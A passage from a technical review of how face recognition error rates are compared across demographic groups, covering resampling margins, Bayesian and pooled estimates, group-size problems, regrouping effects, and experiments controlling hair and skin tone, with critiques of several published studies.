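4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 thousands of times, and use a high percentile of the recorded changes (the 97.5th for 95% confidence) as the margin.
5. Flag any category whose original FNMR differs from the overall rate by more than the margin.

Recording the largest change accounts for the number of categories, since a large change is more likely to occur by chance when there are more of them. In simulations with 400 people, ten attempts each and an FNMR of 2.5%, the margin was 2.0 points with three categories and 3.45 points with six. With 1,200 people, the margins were 1.1 and 1.8 points.

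The paper's version of the limit for ratios works poorly when errors are few. With 400 people in six categories, the limit was a ratio of 536, so hardly any difference could have exceeded it. With 1,200 people, it was 2.8. To avoid dividing by zero, the simulations replace an error rate of zero with 1.5/n, the midpoint between 0 and 3/n, where n is the number of people in the category.

Schuckers and colleagues applied the test to 13,160 people from MORPH-II, a set of photographs of repeat offenders. The overall FNMR was 2.96% and the margin was 0.94 percentage points, so any rate between 2.02% and 3.90% passed. The rates for White people (5.30%) and women (5.66%) were above this range. The threshold was very loose, with an FMR of 10%, so these rates wouldn't apply at a border gate.

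People aged 17 to 30 had an FNMR of 3.47%, which is within that range. The researchers also calculated a range for age alone, using ratios and 90% confidence. That range was 2.54% to 3.19%, so the same group's rate was detectably high by this method. The researchers say testers should choose a method beforehand so that they can't pick whichever gives the answer they like.

The test assumes that people are independent and that every category has enough errors for the count to vary across resamples. A category with no errors has none in any resample, so it adds nothing to the margin. A single margin also depends heavily on the noisiest category, which can make it too wide for large categories. The procedure doesn't extend directly to FMR, because resampling different-person pairs is more complicated.

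### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean equal

*A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (2024) uses the same kind of margin and labels any group outside it "inequitable". A group inside the margin is not necessarily equitable. In the simulation with 400 people and six categories, a category with an FNMR of 5.5% would have fallen inside the margin, although its rate was more than twice the overall 2.5%.

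Suppose a small group contributes 100 independent pairs and has a true FNMR of 4%, while everyone else has a known rate of 2%. At the usual 5% significance level, the tester needs at least six errors to conclude that the group's rate is higher. A group with a true rate of 4% produces six or more errors only about 21% of the time, so roughly four out of five tests would miss the difference.

To support a claim of equality, a tester must decide beforehand how large a difference is tolerable, then show that the whole confidence interval lies within that limit. Suppose the limit is one percentage point and the measured difference is 0.2 points at rates near 2%. With 5,000 pairs in each of two groups, the 95% interval runs from about −0.35 to 0.75, so the data support equality within a point. With 500 pairs in each, it runs from about −1.5 to 1.9. Neither test finds a significant difference, but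 the smaller one can't rule out a gap of almost two points.

Very large tests have the opposite problem, because trivial differences become statistically significant. In the doctoral thesis *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) argues that auditors shouldn't just compare a measured gap with a fixed limit, because this raises false alarms about small groups and misses real but modest differences between large ones. Ferrara recommends hypothesis tests that adapt to group size. These tests address the false alarms, but someone still has to decide whether a real difference of 0.1 points matters.

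### Bayesian estimates and pooling

The thesis reprints a method from *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025). For large groups, the method uses a Wald test, which divides the difference between a group and everyone else by the standard error of that difference. For small groups, it uses a Bayesian estimate, which combines the data with prior assumptions about which rates are plausible. It switches to the Bayesian estimate if any of four counts is below 30. In a test of FNMR, these would be the errors and the correct matches inside and outside the group. At an FNMR of 2%, a group needs about 1,500 pairs to produce 30 errors, so most intersectional groups would get the Bayesian estimate.

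Ferrara and colleagues used census data to compare how often a model predicted a high income for one small group and for everyone else. The group consisted of two girls under 18 whose race was recorded as "Other". The Wald and bootstrap intervals for the difference both ran from −20.4 to −19.2 percentage points, which is far too narrow for a group of two. The Bayesian interval ran from −19.0 to 48.8 points. For a group of 1,522 people, all three methods gave nearly the same interval.

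The method is also more consistent. Ferrara and colleagues randomly split a data set of criminal defendants 20 times, retraining and auditing the model each time. For one small group, a fixed limit of ten points indicated unfairness in about half of the splits, while the new method gave the same result every time.

A group can still be too small for any test to show a difference. If a model gives 90% of people an unfavourable decision, the method can't show that a group with fewer than 35 members is disadvantaged, even if all of them get unfavourable decisions. Face recognition has a similar limit when errors are rare. If the overall FNMR is 2%, a tester needs about 150 pairs from a group, with no errors, to say that the group's rate is lower.

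The researchers didn't test the method on faces, where its default prior would distort estimates for small groups. This prior treats every error rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. With this prior, a group with no errors in 20 pairs gets an estimated FNMR of 4.5%, while a group with 100 errors in 5,000 pairs gets 2.0%. The small group looks worse only because the prior pulls its estimate towards 50%. A prior based on earlier face recognition tests would be more sensible, but the estimate for a tiny group would then depend mostly on those tests. The method also applies the same significance level to each group separately, so an auditor testing many groups should still expect false alarms.

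Pooling uses the other groups as the source of prior information. Lum and colleagues point to random-effects models, which treat the groups' true rates as draws from one common distribution. In its simplest form, pooling moves each group's measured rate towards the average, keeping only this share of its distance from it:

variance of true rates ÷ (variance of true rates + squared standard error)

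Suppose the true rates average 2% with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, and two groups both have a measured rate of 5%. For the group with 1,000 pairs, the estimate keeps 56% of the measured rate's distance from the average, which gives 3.7%. For the group with 100 pairs, it keeps 11%, which gives 2.3%.

Pooling reduces false alarms and usually gives more accurate estimates across many groups. It treats a small group as probably similar to the others until that group's data show otherwise. If software really does work poorly for a small group, pooling will hide much of the problem, especially when the group is very small.

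Regression can instead pool across attributes, for example by estimating one effect for sex and one for race. This assumes that sex has the same effect in every race. In the earlier example, where the software failed Black men and white women three times as often as everyone else, a regression with only those two effects would predict a 2% failure rate for all four groups and miss the problem. Detecting it requires a term for the combination of sex and race, and estimating that term takes data from the small groups. Fitting such models to face data can also be slow, so Fogliato and colleagues left them out of their comparison.

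### Minimum sizes and the search for the worst group

A simpler remedy is to leave out groups below a minimum size. The tester can calculate the minimum from the precision the audit needs. A group with an FNMR of 2% needs 784 independent pairs for a standard error of half a percentage point.

Few face collections have enough images to meet such a minimum when the groups are narrow. In *Assessing Intersectional Bias in Representations of Pre-Trained Image Recognition Models*, Krug and Stober (2025) divided the 86,744 training images in FairFace, a data set designed to be balanced by race, age and gender, into 126 combinations of those traits. The largest group, white women aged 20 to 29, had 2,972 images, and the smallest, Middle Eastern women over 70, had 22. Dropping a group this small is safe only if readers don't take its absence to mean the software works well for it. Lum and colleagues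 warn that leaving out small groups can further marginalise already marginalised people.

Even with a minimum group size, picking the worst of many groups exaggerates its error rate. If ten groups of 1,000 pairs all have a true FNMR of 2%, the worst will measure about 2.7% on average, but the same group would average 2% in a fresh test. When groups truly differ, the one with the highest measured FNMR still tends to look worse than it is, because chance helped make it the highest. If a tester runs 20 independent significance tests at the 5% level on groups that are all equal, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

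*CIFA*, an audit framework that Aslam, Alsayed and colleagues published in August 2026, automates the search for the groups with the lowest accuracy. It combines demographic attributes with features of the photograph, such as lighting, blur and glasses. It then calculates accuracy for every combination, drops those with too few images and ranks the rest. The models it tested guess gender from a photograph, so the results don't measure face recognition.

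The largest gap appeared on UTKFace, a public set of face photographs, where one model was right on 92.34% of all images but only 65.91% of those in the worst group. The paper doesn't report confidence intervals or the minimum group size, but the percentages suggest that the worst groups were small. For example, 65.91% matches 29 correct answers out of 44, and the worst-group results in two other tests match 33 out of 46 and 23 out of 31.

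If the worst group had 44 images, its accuracy of 65.91% would mean 15 errors, with a 95% interval for accuracy from about 51% to 78%. Luck alone is unlikely to explain that many errors, because if the model's accuracy were 92.34% for everyone, the worst of 100 groups of that size would typically have eight or nine. The group is probably hard for the model, though less so than 65.91% suggests.

Aslam and colleagues also retrained the models to reduce the gaps. One method raised the worst accuracy on UTKFace from 65.91% to 70.45%. In a group of 44, that is a difference of two images, and the researchers used only one random seed. A search like CIFA is a reasonable way to find groups that deserve a closer look, but accuracy for those groups has to be measured on photographs that were not used in the search.

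### Grouping people by the first letter of their names

Sorting people by something irrelevant can show how much of a gap comes from chance. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree*, which Khalid Alsayed published in April 2026, uses such a grouping. It divides the people in Labeled Faces in the Wild, a set of celebrity photographs, into four groups by the first letter of their names. The paper reports these results for one face recognition model, to which the last column adds the accuracy that each group's FMR and FNMR imply:

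| First letter | Reported accuracy | FMR | FNMR | Implied accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–F | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.95 to 0.97 |
| G–L | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.94 to 0.96 |
| M–R | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.92 to 0.95 |
| S–Z | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.90 to 0.94 |

The reported accuracies can't be right if the error rates beside them are. A model with an FMR of 0.05 and an FNMR of 0.03 is right on 95% of different-person pairs and 97% of same-person pairs, so its overall accuracy must be between 95% and 97%, whatever the mix of pairs. All four reported accuracies are too low, by much more than rounding could explain.

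A gap of seven points would be hard to interpret even if the accuracies were correct. Chance would typically produce a gap that large if each group had about 100 independent pairs, but not if each had thousands. The paper doesn't report the number of pairs in each group or any confidence intervals, and it leaves bootstrap resampling to future work. It also says that conclusions about fairness depend on how people are grouped, but it shows results for only one grouping.

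The main result of *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* is an index of how much fairness metrics disagree, where zero means perfect agreement. The index rescales each metric to run from 0 to 1 across the groups, then compares each pair of metrics by their rescaled values and their rankings of the groups. The paper reports values from 1.14 to 1.10 across five thresholds and interprets them as substantial disagreement.

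The formula doesn't account for high accuracy being good and high error rates being bad. Applied to the three metrics in the table as they stand, it gives an index of about 0.91. If accuracy is first converted to an error rate, so that higher is worse for all three, the index falls to about 0.02, because the metrics rank the groups in the same order, with A–F best and S–Z worst. The reported values come from other thresholds, so this mistake may not fully explain them. But the paper reports that the ranking part of the index stayed constant across thresholds, as it would if one metric were scored in the opposite direction and the groups kept their order.

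A sound version of this test would compare real demographic groups with random ones. The tester would fix the threshold, report the number of people and pairs in each group, and measure the gap in FNMR between the demographic groups. The tester would then shuffle the labels among people thousands of times, keeping the group sizes the same and each person's photographs together, and measure the gap after each shuffle. If only 1% of the shuffles produced a gap as large as the real one, chance would be a poor explanation for it. To compare two partitions, the tester would do this for each, because the one with more groups produces larger gaps by chance.

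Random groups are a better baseline than groups based on initials, because names can correlate with sex and ethnicity. Random grouping works better for FNMR than for FMR. It mixes demographics within each group, which lowers FMR, so the FMR gaps between random groups are a poor guide to the gaps that chance would produce between real groups.

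## One model measured under several groupings

Researchers can isolate the effect of grouping by keeping the model and photographs fixed and changing only the labels. *Measuring Hidden Bias within Face Recognition via Racial Phenotypes* (Yucer, Tektas and colleagues, 2021) came close to this using Racial Faces in the Wild (RFW), a public test set of about 45,000 photographs sorted into African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian faces. The researchers relabelled everyone in the set by visible features because they considered race too poorly defined, and skin tone too narrow, to explain where a model fails.

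An annotator looked at several photographs of each person and recorded skin type (on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale), eyelid (monolid or other), nose (wide or narrow), lips (full or small), hair type and hair colour. These six features have 21 categories in total. Each person belongs to six categories, one for each feature, so the 21 don't form a partition, although the six skin types do.

Yucer and colleagues tested two models. One was trained on VGGFace2, a racially unbalanced collection of photographs, and the other on a collection with 7,000 people from each of RFW's four races. The results below are for the VGGFace2 model unless stated otherwise.

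### Skin type on its own

For each category, the researchers drew 20,000 same-person pairs and 20,000 different-person pairs at random. They kept the 3,000 same-person pairs with the lowest similarity scores and the 3,000 different-person pairs with the highest, so the test used only hard cases. Type 1 had too few photographs for this and got 602 pairs in total. The accuracies are from the paper and the error rates from Yucer and colleagues' supplement:

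| Skin type | Accuracy (%) | FNMR (%) | FMR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lightest) | 91.31 | 5.99 | 6.45 |
| 2 | 96.22 | 3.10 | 3.90 |
| 3 | 91.72 | 8.63 | 7.73 |
| 4 | 89.90 | 8.30 | 8.53 |
| 5 | 92.15 | 4.07 | 10.33 |
| 6 (darkest) | 93.77 | 4.10 | 7.30 |

The model is more accurate on skin Types 5 and 6 than on Types 1, 3 and 4. But the worst-off group depends on the measure. Type 4 has the lowest accuracy, Type 3 has the highest false non-match rate (FNMR) and Type 5 has the highest false match rate (FMR). Type 5's accuracy is still relatively high because its low FNMR offsets its high FMR.

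The comparison with Type 1 is weak. Type 1 has 602 pairs, so its accuracy has a standard error of at least 1.1 percentage points, which is larger than the gap in accuracy between Type 1 and Type 5. The error rates in the supplement also imply that Type 1's accuracy is about 93.8%, which would put it above Type 5.

Choosing hard pairs probably also made the model look comparatively better on the darker skin types. RFW has three to five photographs of each person, so it contains somewhere between 45,000 and 90,000 same-person pairs. Types 5 and 6 together make up about a quarter of the set, so neither is likely to have 20,000 pairs. The hardest 3,000 pairs from a small pool are easier, on average, than the hardest 3,000 from a large one. This could explain part of the difference in FNMR between Type 3, the most common type, and Types 5 and 6.

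Different-person pairs are plentiful in every category, so the FMR comparison is more reliable. Another test gave consistent results. The researchers drew 10,000 different-person pairs for each combination of two categories, such as Type 3 with wide noses, and pairs involving Type 5, Type 6 or monolid eyes had the highest FMRs. But the result doesn't hold for every model. For the model trained on racially balanced data, Type 5's FMR in the hard-pair test was 5.47%, lower than that of Types 1, 3 and 4.

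### Skin type combined with other features

Yucer and colleagues then grouped people by several features at once. They dropped hair colour, merged the skin types into three bands and removed the rarest combinations, which left 43 groups. They tested each group on 6,000 pairs, or on as many as its photographs allowed. This reversed the order of the skin types:

| Skin types | Number of groups | Mean accuracy, groups counted equally (%) | Mean accuracy, weighted by group size (%) |
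|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 10 | 92.56 | 94.8 |
| 3 and 4 | 24 | 90.6 | 93.3 |
| 5 and 6 | 9 | 86.97 | 89.6 |

The researchers reported averages for the lightest and darkest bands that count each group equally, whatever its size. Weighting the groups by size raises every average but still leaves the darkest skin types more than five points behind the lightest, so tiny groups don't account for that difference.

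Small groups account for much of the spread in accuracy across the 43 groups. Eleven groups have accuracies below 89%, and each makes up less than 1% of the sample. The group with the lowest accuracy, 78.94%, consists of people with dark skin, full lips, wide noses and wavy hair. It makes up 0.32% of the sample, or about 140 photographs of perhaps 30 to 50 people. Without the 22 groups that each make up less than 1% of the sample, the gap between the best and worst groups falls from 17.6 to 7.4 points, and the standard deviation falls from 5.07 to about 2.3.

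The 22 small groups average 87.5% accuracy, compared with 93.3% for the other 21. Chance can't fully explain the small groups' low scores, because it would raise scores about as often as it lowered them. The model may really be less accurate on combinations that were rare in its training data, or rare combinations may contain more labelling mistakes.

The pairs changed along with the groups, so regrouping alone does not explain the reversal. In the single-feature test, two bald people could differ in skin type, eyes, nose and lips. In the combined test they had to match on all four, which makes different people harder to tell apart. The model scored 94.75% on bald people in the single-feature test, even on pairs chosen to be hard. It scored lower on all eleven combined groups of bald people, between 81.24% and 92.50%.

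### Does a wider spread reveal hidden bias?

Yucer and colleagues compared three ways of grouping people: by race, by light or dark skin, and by the researchers' own categories. This time they used the model with balanced training data. Accuracy varied most across the researchers' own categories, and they concluded that these uncovered bias the other groupings had missed.

The comparison can't support this conclusion. The race figures came from another paper, so they don't show how the same pairs behave under a different grouping. The light and dark figures are simple averages of the skin types' accuracies, and averaging six numbers into two nearly always reduces their spread. Accuracy would also vary more by chance with more and smaller groups.

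Whether light or dark skin has the higher average also depends on Type 1. Types 1 to 3 average 93.0% and Types 4 to 6 average 94.2%, so dark skin appears to have the advantage. But Type 1, with 602 pairs, counts for a third of the light average. Without it, light skin averages 94.8%, which is higher than the dark average.

The eyelid finding is better supported. In the combined test, eleven pairs of groups differ only in eyelid type, and the group with monolid eyes has lower accuracy in all eleven. In the five pairs where each group makes up more than 1% of the sample, the gap ranges from 3.0 to 6.8 points. The monolid group also had the lowest accuracy and the highest FMR in the single-feature test. It is less clear whether race labels would have hidden this difference, since many people with monolid eyes are presumably in RFW's Asian group.

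One result for darker skin is also reasonably secure. The largest of the 43 groups, with 13.09% of the sample, combines dark skin, full lips, a wide nose and curly hair. Its accuracy of 89.18% is the lowest of any group with more than 1% of the sample. But the data can't show how much of this is due to skin. In seven pairs of groups, the only difference is that one group has skin Types 5 and 6 and the other has Types 3 and 4. The darker group has the lower accuracy in five of these pairs, but all seven include a group with less than 1% of the sample.

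In the researchers' own results, the wide-nosed group does better in 7 of the 19 comparisons where the other features are the same, so their claim that groups with wide noses always do worse in such comparisons is too strong.

Results for combined attributes sometimes follow the same pattern as results for each attribute alone. *Accuracy comparison across face recognition algorithms* (Cavazos, Phillips and colleagues, 2019) describes a 2016 test in which El Khiyari and colleagues measured a commercial product and a public model, VGG-Face. Accuracy was lower for women, for Black people and for young people when the testers looked at each attribute separately. When they combined the attributes, accuracy was lowest for young Black women and highest for middle-aged white men.

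### Changing who is compared with whom

An auditor can also keep the same groups but change which different-person pairs are compared. Limiting these pairs to people of the same race, sex or age usually raises FMR, as the pair-counting formula implies, and can change which group is worse off.

Suppose a test set is 90% white and 10% East Asian. The FMR is 0.04% between two East Asian people, 0.01% between two white people and 0.001% between people of different races.

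| People compared with | East Asian FMR | White FMR |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone in the test set | 0.0049% | 0.0091% |
| People of the same race only | 0.04% | 0.01% |

With unrestricted pairs, white people have nearly twice the FMR of East Asian people, because most of their comparisons are with other white people. With same-race pairs, the same software at the same threshold gives East Asian people four times the FMR of white people.

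Cavazos and colleagues tested four algorithms on East Asian and Caucasian faces. Three were based on deep neural networks and one was from the previous generation. Using demographics to restrict which faces could be paired changed the estimates of accuracy. All four algorithms needed a higher threshold for East Asian faces to match the FMR for Caucasian faces. The difference between the races also grew as the pairs became harder, so the mix of easy and hard pairs affects the measured gap.

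They also warn against measures that summarise accuracy over every possible threshold. These can be close to perfect for two races even when accuracy differs between them at the strict thresholds operators use. They advise measuring bias separately for each application, using pairs and a threshold that suit it.

Age can distort a comparison in the same way that race can. Cavazos and colleagues describe a study in which Howard, Sirotin and Vemury (2019) tested a leading commercial algorithm and found more false matches among white men than among Black men. Most studies had found the opposite, and Howard and colleagues suggested that the wide range of ages in their data could explain the difference.

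An invented example shows how that might happen. For two men in the same age band, FMR is 0.04% in group A and 0.03% in group B. For two men in different bands, it is 0.005% in both groups. If group A's members are spread evenly over four age bands, a quarter of its pairs share a band and its overall FMR is about 0.014%. If group B's members are spread evenly over two bands, half of its pairs share a band and its overall FMR is about 0.018%. Group B looks worse overall, although the software falsely matches men in the same age band more often in group A.

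Restricting which pairs are compared can also hide a risk. Howard, Sirotin and Vemury used the term "broad homogeneity" for the higher scores that software gives to different people who share demographic traits. In an example from Howard and colleagues, if most people on a wanted list are men, a man who isn't on the list is more likely than a woman to be misidentified, because his face looks male. A test limited to same-sex pairs would miss this difference, because its results don't depend on who is in the database.

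### One threshold for eight groups

Robinson, Livitz and colleagues (2020), in *Face Recognition*, built a test set called Balanced Faces in the Wild so that group size wouldn't complicate the comparison. It has eight groups, the women and men of four ethnicities (Asian, Black, Indian and white). Each group has 100 people, with 25 photographs of each person. The researchers tested SphereFace, a model whose training photographs were about 85% white.

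With a single threshold for everyone, women's false match rate (FMR) was about twice men's. Across the eight groups, the women's groups tended to have FMRs above the intended rate and the men's groups below it. Indian men were an exception when the intended FMR was 1 in 10,000. Grouping the same pairs by ethnicity alone would average each ethnicity's women with its men and hide much of this pattern.

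A threshold gives the intended false match rate (FMR) only for the mixture of people used to set it. *Balancing Biases and Preserving Privacy on Balanced Faces in the Wild* (2021) gives an example in which an FMR of 1 in 10,000 for the whole set rises to 1 in 7,500 if all the users are Asian women, which is a third more false matches than the operator expected.

Robinson and colleagues also tried a separate threshold for each group, which brought every group close to the intended FMR. But an operator would have to know each person's group before making a comparison, and *Balancing Biases and Preserving Privacy on Balanced Faces in the Wild* describes this as impractical for most uses.

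The order of the groups was fairly stable across models. SphereFace did worst on Asian and Indian women. Three other networks did best on white men and worst on Asian women, but they were trained on VGGFace2, the source of the test photographs, so their training data may have included some of the same people.

### Sony's FHIBE test set

The matching models in these studies are old, so their error rates are weak evidence about products sold in 2026. A newer test set, Sony's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), has better photographs and labels, but its published results are also for old models. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) introduced the set, which contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas, all of whom agreed to take part. They reported their own pronouns, age, ancestry and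 skin tone, which avoids some of the problems with labels that annotators guess from photographs.

For face matching, the researchers tested FaceNet, ArcFace and CurricularFace, which date from between 2015 and 2020. They grouped the same collection of faces in four ways. The supplement to *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* lists the share of same-person pairs that each model matched, and subtracting this from 100% gives FNMR. The gaps in FNMR, in percentage points, are:

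| Grouping | Group with the highest FNMR | FaceNet | ArcFace | CurricularFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | she/her | 22 | 11 | 2 |
| Skin type | Type I (lightest) | 23 | 15 | 5 |
| Age band | varies by model | 25 | 4 | 1 |
| Ancestry, five regions | Oceania | 28 | 24 | 22 |
| Ancestry without Oceania | Asia | 10 | 4 | 3 |

A buyer who tolerates gaps of up to five points would accept ArcFace when people are grouped by age but reject it when they are grouped by pronouns or skin type. CurricularFace has the smallest gap in every row, so the choice of grouping doesn't change which model looks fairest.

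The Oceania result is too uncertain to use. The group has 11 people and 126 same-person pairs, so an FNMR of 25% could come from about three people whose photographs never matched. The lightest skin type has only 69 people, but all three models had their highest FNMR on it, whereas people usually expect face recognition to do worse on darker skin.

The method makes all these gaps hard to interpret. Xiang and colleagues set a separate threshold for each group, at the score where 0.1% of its different-person pairs would match. This gave every group the same FMR, so differences between groups could appear only in FNMR. Most groups had 3,000 different-person pairs, so the three highest-scoring pairs largely determined the threshold. For Oceania, which had 1,359 pairs, the threshold depended on one or two.

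ArcFace's results show how much the separate thresholds matter. Its FNMR is 13% for women and 2% for men (with gender inferred from pronouns), which implies about 7% overall. Yet no age band has an FNMR above 6%. With one threshold for everyone, this would be practically impossible, because the overall rate would be an average of the age bands' rates. The age bands' rates are probably lower because many different-person pairs within a band combine a woman and a man, and these pairs score low, so the band can meet the 0.1% target with a lower threshold. The women's group contains only pairs of women, so it needs a higher threshold, and more same-person pairs fail.

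On IMDB-WIKI, a collection of photographs of actors, ArcFace matched 66% of same-person pairs for both women and men, whereas on FHIBE the rates for women and men differed by 11 points. The gap between age bands was 13 points on IMDB-WIKI, compared with 4 on FHIBE. An auditor using FHIBE would therefore conclude that ArcFace is more biased by sex than by age, and one using IMDB-WIKI would conclude the reverse. The datasets differ in both the people and the photographs, so this comparison can't show how much each contributed to the different results.

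FHIBE's labels allow much finer groups. Combining pronouns, age band, ancestry subregion and skin type gives 1,234 groups, with a median of nine photographs each. Participants who submitted photographs of themselves average six each, so a typical group probably contains only one or two people. When Xiang and colleagues compared combinations of labels, they required at least ten people per group and left out face matching because it doesn't produce a score for each photograph.

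The researchers compared combinations of ancestry, gender and skin type for face detection, the step before recognition in which software finds a face in an image. The detector RetinaFace did best on women of Asian ancestry with the lightest skin and worst on men of African ancestry with Type II skin. The detector MTCNN did best on women of African ancestry with Type II skin and worst on men of European ancestry with Type IV skin. They concluded that auditors need to test combinations separately for each model and task.

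## Experiments that hold hairstyle, image quality or skin tone fixed

Regrouping a test set can show which people a model fails on, but not why. Photographs of women and men differ in hair, for example, because women's hair tends to cover more of the face and nearly all beards belong to men. If hair causes some of the errors, a test can find a gap between women and men even when the software handles the faces themselves equally well. Kotwal and Marcel point out that comparisons between groups usually rest on an unspoken assumption that the groups differ only in the demographic attribute. Several teams have tried to make that assumption true, some by selecting photographs so that the groups matched, others by adjusting for differences statistically, and one by generating artificial faces.

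### Hair, beards and the gap between women and men

Researchers at the University of Notre Dame and the Florida Institute of Technology did much of the work on hair. They used a cleaned version of MORPH, a collection of police photographs. It contains 10,941 images of white women, 35,276 of white men, 24,857 of Black women and 56,245 of Black men. On these images, the public model ArcFace has a higher false match rate (FMR) and a higher false non-match rate (FNMR) for women than for men, in both races.

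Early controls by Albiero, Krishnapriya and colleagues didn't remove the accuracy gap between women and men. In *Analysis of Gender Inequality In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2020), they tested only images with neutral expressions, then only those with level heads, then only those with foreheads free of hair and hats, and accuracy was lower for women every time. Training a model on equal numbers of women and men didn't help either.

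Albiero, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy*, looked at how much of the face was visible. Women's photographs showed less of it, because hair covered the ears and cheeks and because women's faces are smaller on average. The researchers blanked out the edges of every photograph, keeping only the area where at least 10% of the women's photographs showed any face. They then paired each woman's photograph with the man's photograph whose visible face overlapped it most. This left 4,730 photographs each of white women and white men, and 12,383 each of Black women and Black men.

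In the matched photographs, women's false non-match rate (FNMR) was the same as men's or slightly lower. Balancing makeup as well lowered white women's FNMR further. In a third collection, of web photographs of Asian celebrities, matching and balancing makeup both narrowed the gap between women's and men's FNMR but didn't close it.

Women's FMR stayed higher than men's in the police photographs. Albiero and colleagues suggested that women's faces vary less than men's, and supported this by showing that women's embeddings lie closer together. But those embeddings came from the same models that gave pairs of women higher similarity scores, so the result restates the FMR gap and can't show that women's faces are more alike.

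*The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem* (Bhatta, Albiero and colleagues, 2022) gives men's beards as another explanation for the gender gap in accuracy. A bearded man and a clean-shaven man are easier to tell apart than two clean-shaven men, so a group that contains both has a lower false match rate (FMR). Automatic classifiers found facial hair in 70% of the white men's photographs, 90% of the Black men's and almost none of the women's. The researchers removed everyone who was bald or had facial hair. They then paired each woman's photograph with one of a man with hair in nearly the same places, and kept only pairs whose hair overlapped by at least 80%.

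They measured the gap with d-prime, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. Zero means that the averages are equal. For ArcFace, the d-prime between women and men changed as follows:

| Photographs | Different-person pairs, before | After matching | Same-person pairs, before | After matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MORPH, Black people | 0.509 | 0.129 | 0.283 | 0.003 |
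| MORPH, white people | 0.246 | 0.185 | 0.208 | 0.004 |
| Notre Dame's own, white people | 0.224 | 0.061 | 0.228 | 0.000 |

### How much hair explains

Bhatta and colleagues describe the fall in d-prime from 0.509 to 0.129 as a 75% reduction in the FMR gap, but d-prime compares average scores, and false matches come from the highest ones. If scores follow a normal curve with the same spread for both sexes, and the threshold gives men an FMR of 1 in 10,000, women's FMR would be 6.6 times men's at a d-prime of 0.509 and 1.7 times at 0.129. For white people in MORPH, the ratio would fall only from 2.6 to 2.0.

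The same-person results are less certain because they come from few pairs. The matched white set had 684 photographs of 522 men and 684 of 481 women, so most people had only one photograph and contributed no same-person pair. To test whether chance could explain the matched results, the researchers also drew 1,000 random subsets of the same size. For different-person pairs of Black people, the random subsets averaged 0.503 with a standard deviation of 0.019, so chance can't explain the matched result of 0.129. For same-person pairs of white people, they averaged 0.402 with a standard deviation of 0.252, so the matched result of 0.004 is only 1.6 standard deviations away.

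The matched men are also unusual, as their photographs make up only 1.9% of the white men's photographs in MORPH and 3.8% of the Black men's. In a check on 100 clean-shaven men of each race, the classifiers correctly labelled 81 of the white men but only 32 of the Black men, partly because shadow and skin pigmentation can look like stubble. Removing beards also narrows the FMR gap at least partly by making men harder to tell apart, which doesn't make women any easier to tell apart.

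Tests of commercial systems support the idea that changes in appearance raise women's FNMR. Sirotin and Vemury (2021) analysed 148 combinations of cameras and matching algorithms from tests for the US Department of Homeland Security. When the stored photographs came from earlier days, sex helped to predict same-person scores in 46% of the combinations, with men scoring higher. With good photographs from the same day, that share fell by more than half, which is consistent with an effect of appearance because hair and makeup change more between days than the shape of a face does.

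There is less evidence on newer models. The group's 2023 chapter, *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy*, reports that an ArcFace model with newer training data was more accurate overall but had the same demographic differences. In *Explainable AI for Analyzing Person-Specific Patterns in Facial Recognition Tasks* (2025), covering the same share of the image lowered similarity scores more for women than for men in almost every test. With 1% covered, the average drop for one older network, VGG-16, was 0.116 for women and 0.080 for men. This complicates the claim that women fail more often only because less of their face is visible. None of these experiments tested a product sold in 2026 with hairstyles matched.

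### Skin lightness and race in commercial systems

*Demographic Effects in Facial Recognition and Their Dependence on Image Acquisition* (Cook, Howard and colleagues, 2019) tested whether race or skin reflectance better predicts performance. Eleven commercial systems each photographed 363 volunteers in a controlled setting, and one leading algorithm scored the photographs against others of the same people. The researchers used enrolment photographs to estimate how much light each person's skin reflected, then fitted linear models that included reflectance, sex, age, height and eyewear.

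Darker skin was associated with longer transactions and lower same-person scores, and skin reflectance predicted both better than self-reported race did. The effect was smaller in systems that were more accurate overall, and it almost vanished in the most accurate one. All the systems used the same matching algorithm, which suggests that the differences between them came from how they took the photographs.

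Sirotin and Vemury found the same pattern in their larger set of systems. They built a model for each system, starting with eight possible factors and keeping those that improved the model's predictions. Skin lightness stayed in 61% of the models and race in 6%, and every model that included race also included lightness. A later government study covered 158 systems and 949 people. According to Biometric Update's *Race, gender bias in matching algorithm remain*, 57% of those systems gave people with darker skin lower similarity scores when comparing images of the same person.

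Skin lightness has an advantage over race labels in these comparisons because it is a finer measure. Two people who both report their race as Black can have very different skin tones, which a single label can't capture. A model that fits better with lightness than with race therefore shows that lightness carries more information about scores, but other factors associated with race may still matter. These studies measured only same-person scores, so their results can't show which groups have more false matches.

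A 2025 follow-up traced one such effect to a specific component. Cook, Cuffney and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Differentials in Deployed Biometric Systems Caused by Open-Source Face Detectors*, tested two automatic photo kiosks on 624 volunteers before wide deployment. One kiosk failed to get a usable photograph of two people and the other, System B, failed for 44. System B's failure rate depended on how the researchers grouped the same volunteers:

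| Grouping | Lowest failure rate | Highest failure rate | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Women, 4.8% | Men, 9.6% | 4.8 |
| Race | White, 4.0% | Black, 9.4% | 5.4 |
| Age | 31 to 45, 4.4% | Over 60, 11.3% | 6.9 |
| Glasses | Without, 3.3% | With, 15.4% | 12.1 |
| Skin lightness | A light band, 0% | Darkest band, 17.7% | 17.7 |
| Head covering | Without, 4.6% | With, 24.1% | 19.5 |

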